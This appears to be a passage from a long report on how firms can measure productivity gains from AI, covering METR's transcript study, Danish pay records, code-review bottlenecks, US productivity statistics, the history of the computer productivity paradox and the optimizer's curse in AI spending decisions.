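METR has tried a similar method on its own staff, with better data on how long they worked. It collected 5,305 transcripts that seven technical employees had produced with Claude Code in January 2026. It estimated their working time by counting the ten-minute periods in which they had typed at least one message, counting each period only once even if an employee was running several agents. METR then had an AI model estimate how long an experienced software engineer would have needed to produce the same results without AI, and told it to ignore failed work and time spent setting up the agents.

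The estimated speed gains ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The study's author calls them a soft upper bound on the employees' real productivity gains, for several reasons:

- **The AI judge probably overestimated the time without AI.** METR could compare it with only 34 human estimates, and most of those were lower. When several employees estimated their own speed gains over a few days, all of their figures were below the ones from the transcripts.
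- **Some of the work was worth little.** One employee reviewed eight pull requests and said that the equivalent of 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. They made up about 47% of the time that the work would supposedly have taken by hand.
- **Employees did other work too.** Someone who spends four hours coding at four times the normal speed and four hours in meetings has an overall speed gain of 2.5 times. If the comparison is with the work they did before AI, the gain is only 1.6 times, because the old eight-hour day would now take five hours.

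The bound is soft because the transcripts leave out other uses of AI, which could have saved more time, though METR doubts that they did for these employees.

The employee with the largest speed gain ran an average of more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may save a lot of time, and trials in which people do one task at a time could miss that benefit. But METR could not establish the cause from only seven people, and the extra tasks may have been less valuable.

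A company with access to its own transcripts could use this method to see which kinds of work its staff give to AI and where the savings might be largest. It would need to ask some staff how long the work would have taken without AI and whether they would have done it at all. METR also suggests testing the method alongside a randomized trial, which would show how far estimates from transcripts exceed the measured gain.

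## Pay records, company data and national statistics

Trials are scarce, and surveys, pilots and usage logs mostly depend on guesses about how long work would have taken without AI. Official records of pay and hours, logs from software development tools and national accounts avoid that problem, because people compile them for other reasons. But none of them records what a firm gained from AI, so researchers have to infer the gain from related data.

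### Pay and hours in Denmark

The most detailed evidence from pay records comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with the national statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations where AI chatbots seemed especially useful, including software developers, accountants, teachers and office clerks. They invited 115,000 workers in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and about 25,000 answered each time. The 2024 respondents came from 7,000 workplaces. Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to official monthly records of each respondent's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

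Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users in the same occupation if their employer encouraged chatbot use, and about 4% more if it didn't. The whole difference existed before ChatGPT was released, so a firm that compared its AI users with its other employees would have mistaken it for an effect of the tool.

Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how much each group's earnings had changed since November 2022, a method called difference-in-differences. If users earned 9% more than non-users both before and after that date, the estimated effect is zero. Their estimates for earnings, hours and hourly wages were close to zero, and precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. An earlier version of the study gave a limit of about 1%, which *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) still quotes.

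Three-quarters of these same users reported that chatbots saved them time, and 16% reported saving more than an hour on each day they used one. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated the share of working hours saved by combining these answers with how often people used chatbots. Someone who reported saving 15 to 60 minutes once a week, for example, counted as saving 37.5 minutes, or 1.6% of a 40-hour week. The average across all users was about 3%, and occupational averages ranged from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals.

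A saving of 3% isn't much bigger than the 2% limit on the pay effect. If employers had passed on half of it, pay would have risen by 1.5%, too little for the study to detect. The results for heavy users are more informative, because someone who saves 90 minutes a day saves 19% of an eight-hour day, and passing on even a quarter of that would raise pay by nearly 5%. Humlum and Vestergaard found no sign of a pay rise among daily users or those who reported the largest savings, although estimates for small groups are less precise.

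Their method could detect some changes. Users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation since ChatGPT appeared, and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, but they were too few to affect the average. It is also unclear how much chatbots helped people change jobs, since people new to a job may find a chatbot more useful.

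### Why saved time may not reach pay or output

Workers may have overestimated their savings, as developers did in METR's first trial. But real savings could also leave pay unchanged. An employer who doesn't notice that a task has become quicker has no reason to pay more for it, and one who does notice can keep the benefit. Some workers may accept the same pay because the job has become easier or more interesting. Rigid pay scales are a less convincing explanation, because the results did not differ between software developers, whose employers can set pay individually, and teachers, whose pay depends mostly on central agreements. The workers themselves saw no conflict between saving time and earning the same, and almost 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

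Among users who reported saving time, 85% said they spent at least some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% mentioned breaks or leisure. AI had created some of this other work. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, and the share was roughly twice as high where employers promoted them. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output or making sure that its use met ethical and legal standards. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported new work, largely monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

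If staff produce more with AI and earn the same, their employer keeps the whole gain. The Danish study can't show whether this happened, because its data on firms' revenue end in 2022. It does show that employers were not saving on labor. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed by the same amount as at other workplaces, to within 2%, and wage bills did not fall. Any return these workplaces had earned by the end of 2024 must have come mainly from more or better output, or from lower spending on something other than staff.

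The records also stop before AI agents became common at work. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) includes figures up to mid-2026 and compares occupations by how much advances in AI had increased their exposure. Over three years, real hourly pay rose about 2% more for each standard deviation of extra exposure, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 3.5%. Weekly hours rose by 12 minutes, and employment did not detectably change. Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, also found that earnings rose in highly exposed occupations after ChatGPT was released.

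These results contradict the Danish ones less directly than they seem to, because they compare whole occupations, including people who never use AI, and because average pay in an occupation can rise when firms hire fewer juniors. The 2% estimate is also the least robust of the study's main results. Still, it is some reason not to assume that the Danish findings for 2024 hold today.

### Code written, reviewed and delivered

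Software firms have a more direct record of output. Their development tools log when a programmer proposes a change, when a colleague approves it and when it reaches customers. But the apparent gain depends on which stage a firm counts. A firm that counted only lines of code written would miss any increase in review time. Review time rose by 441% in the team records that Michels and colleagues cite.

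Even if AI causes no extra reviewing, faster coding has a limited effect on the whole job. Suppose writing code is 30% of the work, and the rest is planning, testing, reviewing and talking to people. Doubling the speed of writing cuts that 30% to 15%, so the total time falls by 15%. The same team can then deliver about 18% more in the same hours (1 / 0.85 = 1.18). Making the tool much faster adds surprisingly little:

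| Speed of writing code | Total time saved | Extra output in the same hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 15% | 18% |
| 5 times | 24% | 32% |
| 10 times | 27% | 37% |
| Instant | 30% | 43% |

Extra review time can quickly cancel the saving. If review was originally 10% of the work and now takes 50% longer, it adds 5 percentage points, and the total saving falls from 15% to 10%. If review takes two and a half times as long, the saving is zero. With a rise of 441%, the saving would disappear even if review had originally taken only 3.4% of the team's time. This assumes that the 441% refers to hours of labor. Tools often log only when a change enters and leaves review, so the recorded time includes waiting for a reviewer, which delays the product but doesn't take up anyone's working time.

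The table also assumes that people can move between stages. Suppose instead that a team's programmers write 50 changes a week and a separate group of reviewers can check 50. AI doubles the number written to 100. The team still delivers only 50 a week, so after four weeks 200 changes are waiting for review. A manager who measures output by code written would see it double, even though customers are getting no more changes than before. The team will deliver more only when some of the programmers start reviewing or the reviewers get faster too.

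Counting changes that reach customers avoids this mistake, but it doesn't measure how large or valuable the changes are or how many need repairs later. The logs also lack a comparison group. Teams that use AI heavily may have newer projects or better programmers, much as Danish chatbot users had higher pay before chatbots were available.

### The case that AI is already raising US productivity

National statistics cover the whole economy, and in the United States they show that productivity growth has picked up. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year in the previous business cycle. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so the recent pace is fast only compared with the previous cycle. Syverson (2026) notes in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that productivity grew by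 about 3% a year in the boom of 1995 to 2004.

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who studied the customer support agents, argues that AI is now part of the reason US productivity is growing faster. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) summarizes his case. The government had cut its estimate of US jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output kept growing strongly. From these figures, Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity rose by about 2.7% that year, nearly twice the average of the past decade. He thinks firms are starting to benefit from earlier investment in AI, which is the upward part of the productivity J-curve.

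The revision removed about 400,000 jobs from a total of roughly 160 million, which by itself raises output per worker by only a quarter of a percent. Most of the case for a productivity increase therefore depends on strong output. Estimates of the increase also differed. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* put it at 1.9% for 2025, close to the long-run average.

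Others have found the newer figures persuasive. The economist Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains in individual studies were not yet visible in national data. He changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision, and said the data were showing signs of AI gains.

Brynjolfsson has also bet the economist Robert Gordon that US productivity growth will average more than 1.8% a year from early 2020 to the end of 2029, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Growth has averaged 2.3% so far, so he would lose only if it averaged less than about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade. But the bet concerns only how fast productivity grows, not why, so he could win it and still be wrong about AI.

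### Remote work, smaller payrolls and other causes

The main difficulty with crediting AI is that productivity started to improve too early. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on national productivity has so far been small. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that the economist Nicholas Bloom thinks working from home is a likelier cause. That fits the dates better, although many other things changed in 2020. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts productivity growth in most of the 2010s at 1% a year, whereas Syverson puts it at 1.5%. With recent growth of about 2%, the first figure implies an improvement twice as large as the second.

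Another possibility is that firms are getting by with fewer people. If a company employs 100 people to do work that 90 could do, and then lets ten go, output per worker rises by 11% without any new technology. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that falling hours and slow hiring have inflated the recent figures. In 冯's *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (2026), the economist Ilian Mihov said that large technology companies had hired too many people around the pandemic and were using AI as an excuse to let them go.

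Total factor productivity should help distinguish these explanations, because it also accounts for capital. Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026) reports that the economist Ernie Tedeschi found output per hour had risen 2.5% in a year while total factor productivity had barely changed. He attributes the extra output to firms using their existing equipment more heavily. CSIS similarly estimates that, after adjusting for how intensively firms used their resources, total factor productivity grew just 0.07% over a period when labor productivity grew about 2.5%.

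Labor productivity has pulled ahead of total factor productivity, which is probably the best evidence so far against a large AI effect, but it doesn't rule out an early one. Federal Reserve researchers noted in Fortune (2026) that the same thing happened in the mid-1990s, during the computer and internet boom. CSIS replies that the current data look nothing like that period.

Comparisons between industries are also inconclusive. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth, but that adoption explained little of the national improvement, most of which came from a few industries. Tedeschi found that the industries now using AI most were already ahead before the pandemic. They may have adopted AI because they tend to make good use of new technology.

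Several of these causes could be contributing at once. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, told 冯 in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to productivity since 2019, a period in which productivity grew by roughly 14%. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) wrote in November that he believed AI was beginning to raise productivity slightly, but that the signs were "debatable and not large". He sees a much clearer effect on demand. He estimates that building data centers has raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Stronger demand can itself raise output per hour for a while, as firms get more from the staff and equipment they already have. Some of the growth that looks like a benefit of using AI could therefore come from spending on it.

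### Gains that the records could miss

Official records could also be missing real improvements. The IMF (2026) published an argument that GDP data overstate AI's immediate contribution, because they count huge spending on equipment, and understate its wider effect. Firms often treat the cost of training models and building applications as a running expense, so the accounts leave out an asset that will be useful for years. National accounts can also miss better quality, such as when a law firm's contracts contain fewer mistakes but cost the same. Pay records have the same problem. More than half of the Danish users said that chatbots had improved the quality of their work, but their earnings would not reflect this unless their employer paid them for it.

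The objection is reasonable, but it leaves the size of the missing gains unknown. Quality was hard to measure before AI as well, so poor measurement can hide an acceleration in productivity only if the unrecorded part is growing faster than it used to. Records can also overstate gains, for instance by counting a program as finished when it will need expensive repairs. And the objection matters less to a company than to a statistician. Better contracts should eventually bring the law firm more clients, higher fees or fewer negligence claims. If none of these happens, the improvement may be good for its clients, but it won't pay for the software. The firm can also check quality directly by counting the mistakes in a sample of contracts from before and after it adopted the software.

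### What national figures imply for a single firm

Even accurate national figures would be a poor guide to any particular company's productivity. Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive because they are paying people to work out how to use AI. Most have barely started using it. Perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a lot. Suppose the successful 10% raise their productivity by 20% over three years, another fifth of firms become 3% less productive, and the rest stay the same. If the firms are of similar size, national productivity rises by 1.4%, or less than half a percentage point a year.

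An effect that small is hard to see in data that statisticians keep revising. The government first put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), and raised this to 4.9% a month later. It also raised its estimate of growth over the full year from 2.1%, the figure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4%. That 0.3-point revision is more than half the size of the yearly effect in the example.

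National gains also tend to arrive late. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the usual sequence for a technology with many uses. The technology gets better and cheaper, then firms adopt it widely, and only then does it measurably raise national productivity. Early adopters could be well ahead of the average. Some of their gains may never show up in the national total, because when a firm uses AI to win customers from a rival, the rival's earnings fall.

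National figures are more useful for checking claims about the typical firm. If every company had become 20% more productive over the past three years, national productivity growth would have been about six percentage points a year higher, and no revision or measurement problem could plausibly hide that. A vendor who promises such a gain is therefore promising a result far above the average. Some buyers may achieve it, but the evidence would have to come from their own records. Strong national growth also doesn't show that a company's own AI tools are working, since most of that growth probably has other causes.

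## The dispute over computers and productivity since 1987

People who expect AI to pay off in time often point out that computers also seemed disappointing at first. Economists argued for more than a decade about why computers had not raised productivity, and many of the same arguments have returned with AI.

In *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987), the economist Robert Solow reviewed a book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. They believed programmable automation was a revolution, but wrote that they did not need to show any break in productivity growth. Solow called this a "cop-out". He wrote that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan, during what everyone felt to be a technological revolution, and that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists now call this mismatch the Solow paradox, or the productivity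 paradox.

According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology, US output per hour grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997. The slowdown began in the early 1970s, when computers made up less than 1% of business equipment and buildings by value, so they can hardly have caused it, but it was puzzling that they had not reversed it.

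### Four explanations

Brynjolfsson (1993), in *The Productivity Paradox of Information Technology*, reviewed the research that followed, some of it discouraging. Loveman studied 60 business units and found that information technology had added roughly nothing to their output. Morrison and Berndt estimated that an extra dollar spent on it in manufacturing brought in only about 80 cents. Brynjolfsson, who now argues that AI is raising US productivity, sorted the possible explanations into four groups: mismeasurement, delay, redistribution and mismanagement.

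The mismeasurement explanation is that computers improved things statisticians did not count. A clothing maker might use computers to offer shirts in more colors and sizes. Each shirt then costs more to make, so measured productivity falls even if customers like the choice. Baily and Gordon's corrections for several such problems added 2.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth in finance, insurance and real estate between 1973 and 1987. Brynjolfsson suspected that mismeasurement explained most of the paradox. Skeptics replied that service had become worse by many measures, and doubted the value of "six dozen brands of breakfast cereal". As with AI, poor measurement could explain slow growth only if the errors had been getting larger.

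If the problem was delay, the benefits were real but had not yet arrived. In one survey, many executives expected investments in information technology to take as long as five years to pay off.

Redistribution means that firms used computers to take business from each other, for instance through better market research, without adding to total output. This could explain weak national productivity figures, but not weak results at the firms that spent the most on computers, because those firms should have gained customers.

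Finally, managers may have spent the money badly. Large firms did surprisingly little formal analysis before they bought computers. Brynjolfsson also warned that faster processing could create a bottleneck at each person who had to handle the information, much as AI-written code now piles up awaiting review. He reasoned that managers keep buying computers because they are getting some benefit "or at least believe they are".

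These explanations lead to different decisions. If the benefits are real but unmeasured, a firm may be right to keep spending even though its accounts show no gain. If managers are wasting the money, the firm should stop spending until it has fixed its processes.

### Why computers could not have mattered much at first

Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, argued that there was little to explain. They used growth accounting, which divides output growth among the inputs that produced it. An input's contribution is its share of total income multiplied by its growth rate. Suppose computers earn 1% of all income and the stock of computers grows by 25% a year. Computers then add 0.25 percentage points to annual output growth (1% × 25%), even though the stock triples in five years.

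Between 1970 and 1992 the stock of computers grew by 27.6% a year, but because computers earned only 0.6% of business income, they contributed only about 0.16 points a year to output growth of 2.77%. Productivity growth had slowed by much more, about 1.5 points, in the early 1970s. Oliner and Sichel therefore replied to Solow that computers were not "everywhere" in the sense that matters for growth.

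Nobody records how much income a computer earns, so economists had to estimate it. One estimate was based on the assumption that computers earned the same net return as other business capital, 12.3% a year, plus 24.3% to cover their rapid loss of value. On that assumption, $1,000 of computers earned a firm $366 a year. Most of that went toward replacing the machines, and after subtracting this cost, computers added only 0.06 percentage points to growth.

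Oliner and Sichel tested the case in which computers were much more profitable than other equipment. They used an early estimate by Brynjolfsson and Hitt that computers returned 81% a year before depreciation. This raised the computers' contribution to growth to 0.35 points for 1987 to 1991, which is still small beside the slowdown. Brynjolfsson's own rough calculation also gave a small figure. If information technology was worth 10% of national income and earned 20% a year, it had raised income by 2% over about 30 years, or less than 0.1 points a year.

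National statistics could not have shown whether computers were a good investment. Oliner and Sichel's method can't show it either, because it assumes that computers earn a normal return, which is what a manager deciding whether to buy them would need to find out. The economic historian Paul David also objected that computers' small share of income explains why they had not raised growth much, but not why total factor productivity growth had collapsed.

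### The electric motor as a precedent

In *The dynamo and the computer*, David (1990) compared computers with electric power in factories. He thought a long delay before productivity gains was normal for a technology with so many uses. A factory that ran on steam or water had to place its machines near the shafts and rods that carried the power, while electric motors let engineers arrange the machines in the order the work required. But according to Brynjolfsson's summary of the argument, the big productivity gains came only after about twenty years, when firms built new factories designed for electricity. A firm that put electric motors into an old factory kept the old layout and missed most of the benefit.

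David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, also described how office computers could disappoint. In the 1970s firms bought dedicated word processors for repetitive documents such as contracts and insurance forms. Personal computers replaced these in the 1980s because they could do much more, but somebody had to adapt them to each task, maintain them, keep backups and help users. The total cost of owning one could be ten times its purchase price. Staff started producing typeset reports and illustrated presentations, and few firms checked whether a business letter now took less time. Some of this output resembled METR's Cadillac tasks, which people do only because a new tool has made them quick.

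David called himself a "cautious optimist". He expected productivity growth to recover strongly but wrote that this was not guaranteed, and that firms could waste resources on "blind alleys" along the way. He coined the phrase "technological presbyopia" to describe how enthusiasts see the distant future clearly but not the obstacles just ahead.

The comparison with electricity shows that a useful technology can take decades to raise productivity, but it is hard to disprove because it gives no date by which computers should have done so. David quoted the economists Blinder and Quandt, who worried that the long run was an "uncomfortably vague" time-scale.

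### What happened inside firms

Computers appeared more productive in data on individual firms than in the national figures. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) summarized studies of more than 300 large firms between 1988 and 1992. Each dollar's worth of computers was associated with more than 60 cents of extra output a year, compared with ownership costs of about 42 cents a year.

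Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied more than 600 firms from 1987 to 1994. When they compared changes in computer use with changes in productivity over a single year, the benefits of computers roughly equaled their costs. Over longer periods, the measured benefits were two to eight times larger. They interpreted this to mean that a computer has a modest effect by itself and a larger one after the firm has reorganized around it. Errors in the data could also produce some of this pattern, because they tend to hide more of the effect over one year than over several.

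A manufacturer of medical products, which the researchers called MacroMed, shows what reorganization can involve. It bought flexible, computer-controlled machines to offer more varied products, and changed how it paid and organized its workers. But the workers kept following old rules. One said the key to productivity was to avoid stopping a machine to change products. This had made sense with the old equipment, but it wasted the flexibility of the new machines and left large piles of half-finished goods. MacroMed eventually moved the machines to a new site with young workers who had not learned the old habits. Productivity improved so much that managers had the windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

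Baxter, a hospital supplier, built an ordering system to save its salespeople from writing out purchase orders by hand. The system cost $30 million to build and about $3 million a year to run, and it saved $10 million to $15 million a year, so it paid for itself in roughly two and a half to four years. Baxter then used the data to take over managing hospitals' stockrooms, and its managers believed the extra sales were worth more than the original savings.

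Such cases are good evidence that reorganization can matter, but researchers tend to write about firms where something notable happened. In a larger sample, firms that were above average in both computer spending and decentralized decision-making were about 5% more productive than firms that were above average in only one. But computers and decentralization might not have caused the difference, because good managers might choose both and also make their firms more productive in other ways. Doms, Dunne and Troske found that factories with advanced technology were often more productive than other factories before they installed it, just as Danish chatbot users earned more than non-users before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson and Hitt replied that statistical corrections for this problem usually increased the estimated benefit of computers, though they admitted that good data for such corrections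 were scarce.

### The acceleration after 1995

In the second half of the 1990s productivity growth finally picked up. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, reported that output per hour grew by 2.66% a year from 1996 to 1999, compared with 1.61% from 1991 to 1995. They had predicted in 1994 that more spending on computers would probably not cause a big increase in growth. Now the same method credited information technology with about two-thirds of the acceleration:

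| Source of the acceleration | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More computers, software and communication equipment per hour worked | 0.46 |
| More efficient production of computers and their chips | 0.26 |
| More efficient production of other chips | 0.11 |
| Higher total factor productivity growth in other industries | 0.32 |
| More of other kinds of capital per hour worked | 0.04 |
| Slower improvement in the quality of the workforce | −0.13 |
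| Total (figures do not add exactly because of rounding) | 1.05 |

Computer hardware's contribution to output growth rose from about a quarter of a percentage point in the early 1990s to 0.62 points in the late 1990s because firms were buying computers much faster. Growth in the stock of hardware rose from 17.5% to 36% a year, and the share of income earned by hardware rose from 1.4% to 1.8%.

Robert Gordon, the economist who later made the productivity bet with Brynjolfsson, disagreed. In 1999 he calculated that much of the acceleration came from the economic boom and would fade. After removing the effects of the boom and of some changes in how statisticians measured prices, he found an increase of about 0.3 points, all from more efficient production of computers. By his estimate, firms that only used computers contributed nothing to the acceleration. Oliner and Sichel replied that Gordon's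 own calculation with revised data gave an increase of 0.5 points, which left 0.2 for causes other than computer production. But they had not tried to separate the boom from the lasting trend, so they could not rule out that some of the acceleration was temporary.

Kevin Stiroh had also found a sharp contrast between industries that produced computers and industries that used them. David suspected that part of this contrast came from how statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality. Brynjolfsson and Hitt gave the example of an insurer that keeps spending the same amount on computers as their price halves. Statisticians then count it as using twice as many computers, so it has to produce more to keep its measured productivity from falling.

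Researchers disagreed even about the effect of hardware alone. For 1996 to 1998, Oliner and Sichel estimated that computers added 0.58 percentage points a year to growth, while Jorgenson and Stiroh put it at 0.36 and Whelan at 0.82. Kiley calculated that computers reduced growth by 0.27 points a year from 1985 to 1998, because he subtracted the output that firms lost to disruption when they installed computers. These economists had similar data, and most of the differences came from their assumptions.

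Growth in output per hour slowed again after about 2004, from around 3% a year to about half that in the business cycle before the pandemic. In a review of *The Second Machine Age*, an optimistic book by Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, Starr pointed out that recent technology had not yet produced sustained productivity gains.

### The productivity J-curve

AI then revived the paradox. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argued that optimism about a technology can be justified even when the statistics are disappointing, because both are likely when an economy is restructuring. They later attributed the productivity J-curve, a dip in measured productivity followed by a recovery, to intangible investments such as staff training and new processes. Accountants record most of this spending as a cost and leave out the asset it creates, so productivity looks too low while firms are investing and too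 high later, when the unrecorded assets contribute to output.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them redesign the firm's processes instead of producing output. They then return to their old jobs, and the new processes let the firm produce 104 units a year.

| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers producing output | 100 | 90 | 100 |
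| Workers redesigning processes | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Recorded output | 100 | 90 | 104 |
| Recorded productivity | 100 | 90 | 104 |
| Total factor productivity if the redesign counts as an investment | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The recorded figure falls by 10% and then jumps by almost 16%, although the firm is equally efficient throughout. In the last row, the redesign counts as ten units of output in each of the first two years, and the four extra units a year from the third year onwards count as the return on that 20-unit investment. The return is 20% a year, so the firm will recover the lost output by the end of the seventh year, ignoring interest.

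If the redesign had failed, output would still have fallen to 90 and then returned to 100 in the first two years.

The low point can also last a long time. Brynjolfsson noted in 1993 that if firms spend more on software and training every year, the cost of each new round hides the benefits of the last. In the published version of *Beyond Computation*, he and Hitt suggested that the revival of productivity growth in the late 1990s might partly reflect intangible investments from earlier years, which fits the later part of the curve.

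These investments may have been very large. Brynjolfsson and Yang found that each dollar of computer capital at big American firms between 1987 and 1994 was associated with $5 to $20 of stock market value. One interpretation is that every dollar of computers came with $4 to $19 of training, software and new processes that did not appear in the accounts. Investors may also have been paying for good management at firms that happened to own a lot of computers.

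Oliner and Sichel objected to Kiley's negative estimate because it implied that spending on training and support would drop sharply once firms had finished installing computers, whereas even mature systems need constant "care and feeding". AI also has continuing costs. Redesigning a workflow once may bring benefits for years, but the time staff spend checking AI output every week is a running cost, and a firm that counts it as an investment will expect a recovery that won't happen.

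### How far the comparison with AI holds

Baslandze and colleagues see several similarities between AI and earlier technologies. Large firms have led adoption, executives perceive gains before they appear in revenue, routine clerical work is among the first to change, and firms are again having to reorganize. Results with computers were uneven. Cron and Sobol studied 138 medical supply wholesalers and found that heavy users of computers tended to be either very good or very bad performers. One explanation was that computers helped well-organized firms and further confused badly organized ones. If AI does the same, the average return will be a poor guide to what most firms can expect.

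Most firms rent AI through subscriptions, whereas in the 1990s they bought computers. Baslandze and colleagues estimate that extra capital per worker accounts for only about 15% of the productivity growth that executives' answers imply AI will bring in 2026. In the 1990s boom, extra information technology capital accounted for nearly half of the acceleration in productivity growth. Owning computers was a serious risk because they became obsolete very quickly. Oliner and Sichel calculated that a personal computer in 1997 had to earn 68% of its value a year to give its owner a net return of 4%. An AI subscriber leaves most of that risk to the vendor and can cancel. But the firm cannot recover what it spends on training or redesigned processes, which took the longest to pay off with computers.

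Subscriptions are also cheap relative to the gains executives expect. The median small firm in the survey planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median implied gain in revenue per worker at small firms was about 1.6%. At a firm with revenue of $200,000 per employee, that gain would be worth $3,200, or about nine times the spending. Researchers found similarly high returns on computers and took them as a sign of unrecorded investment in reorganization. The same could be true of AI. However, the computer studies used firms' recorded output, while the AI gains in this survey are executives' own estimates, so the high returns could instead reflect optimism.

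AI tools also change within months. Computers improved quickly too, but a factory laid out for electric motors could stay useful for decades. In the example above, the firm needs five years after the workers return to production to recover the 20 units it gave up for the redesign. If a new generation of AI makes the redesign obsolete after two years, the firm will recover only 8. But more capable tools might fit into existing processes with less redesign, so the gains could arrive sooner than they did with computers. The history of computers does not show which effect will be stronger.

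Another difference is that METR has tested whether developers can judge their own speed with AI. The old dispute was mostly about whether the statistics had missed real gains. Brynjolfsson allowed that managers might be mistaken about the benefits, but the studies he reviewed compared spending with output and did not test users' judgment. In METR's early 2025 study, developers felt faster with AI although they were slower. A company therefore can't assume that its accounts have missed a gain just because its staff are sure there is one.

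### Why the history cannot show that AI will pay off

Electric motors and computers are famous because they succeeded. Suppose 20 technologies disappoint people at first and five of them later succeed. A historian who studies only those five will find a delay followed by success every time, although the chance of success was one in four. To use the delay as evidence that AI will succeed, we would also need to know how many technologies disappointed people at first and never succeeded.

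The J-curve can also make bad results look like good news. Kikuchi (2026), in *The Innovation Tax*, estimates that adopting generative AI lowered American banks' return on equity by 4.28 percentage points, and interprets this as the cost of investing in future dominance. But a bank that had wasted its money would show the same fall. The estimate is also weak, because Kikuchi counts a bank as an adopter if its financial filings mention generative AI. Kikuchi also predicted that large banks would suffer more, found that small ones did, and then attributed this to economies of scale.

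Pessimists cannot rely on the history either. In 1994, weak results and careful arithmetic both suggested that computers would add little to growth, but productivity growth began to accelerate less than two years later.

A company that blames its poor results on a delay should be able to say what is causing the delay. MacroMed's managers looked at how people were using the new machines and found workers avoiding product changes because of an old rule. They could then test this explanation by running the same machines with workers who had never learned the rule. A firm that expects AI to pay off later could run a similar test. It would first decide how much output should rise and by when, then have one team change the process it thinks is causing the delay.

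## How inflated estimates affect spending and the speed of adoption

A company that expects AI to pay off later still has to decide how much to spend on it now. The usual rule is to adopt a tool when its estimated gain exceeds its cost. Suppose a developer costs a firm $200,000 a year, and a coding agent adds $12,000 to that, including usage, training and checking. The agent breaks even if it raises the developer's output by 6%. A firm that estimates a 12% gain will buy the agent and lose money if the true gain is 4%, while a firm that estimates 5% will miss a good investment if the true gain is 9%.

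Firms can overestimate or underestimate productivity gains, but these errors don't cancel out. Firms fund the projects with the highest estimates, and those estimates are the most likely to be too high.

### Why the best-looking project tends to disappoint

In 2006 the decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler called this problem the optimizer's curse. Every estimate contains some random error, which can make it too high or too low. Picking the project with the highest estimate tends to favor one with an error on the high side, so the chosen project's estimate is too high on average, even if nobody has exaggerated anything.

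Suppose a firm tests three AI tools that have no effect on output, and its errors average zero with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. On average, the best-looking tool will appear to raise output by about 3.4%. If the firm tests ten such tools, the best-looking one will appear to raise output by about 6.2% on average, enough to pass the 6% threshold.

The problem shrinks when one option is much better than the rest, but more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revised that paper's figures after one was traced to a faulty simulation. If the true values of three options are spaced one standard deviation of the estimation error apart, a decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time. The chosen option still falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper.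 For the firm in the example, the corrected shortfall is about 2.2 percentage points.

INFORMS's *The Optimizer's and Winner's Curses*, a talk on how companies choose projects, notes that executives may blame this recurring disappointment on optimistic evaluators. A firm that replaced them with perfectly neutral ones would still be disappointed.

### Correcting a pilot result

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the firm would have expected before it saw the result. That earlier expectation is called the prior, and it can come from similar projects elsewhere. If the true gains and the errors both follow bell curves, the correction is:

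expected true gain = prior mean + k × (estimate − bias − prior mean)

k = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The bias is the average amount by which estimates of this kind are too high, for instance because staff overstate their savings. The noise is the remaining random error. The weight k is close to 1 when estimates are precise and close to 0 when they are mostly noise.

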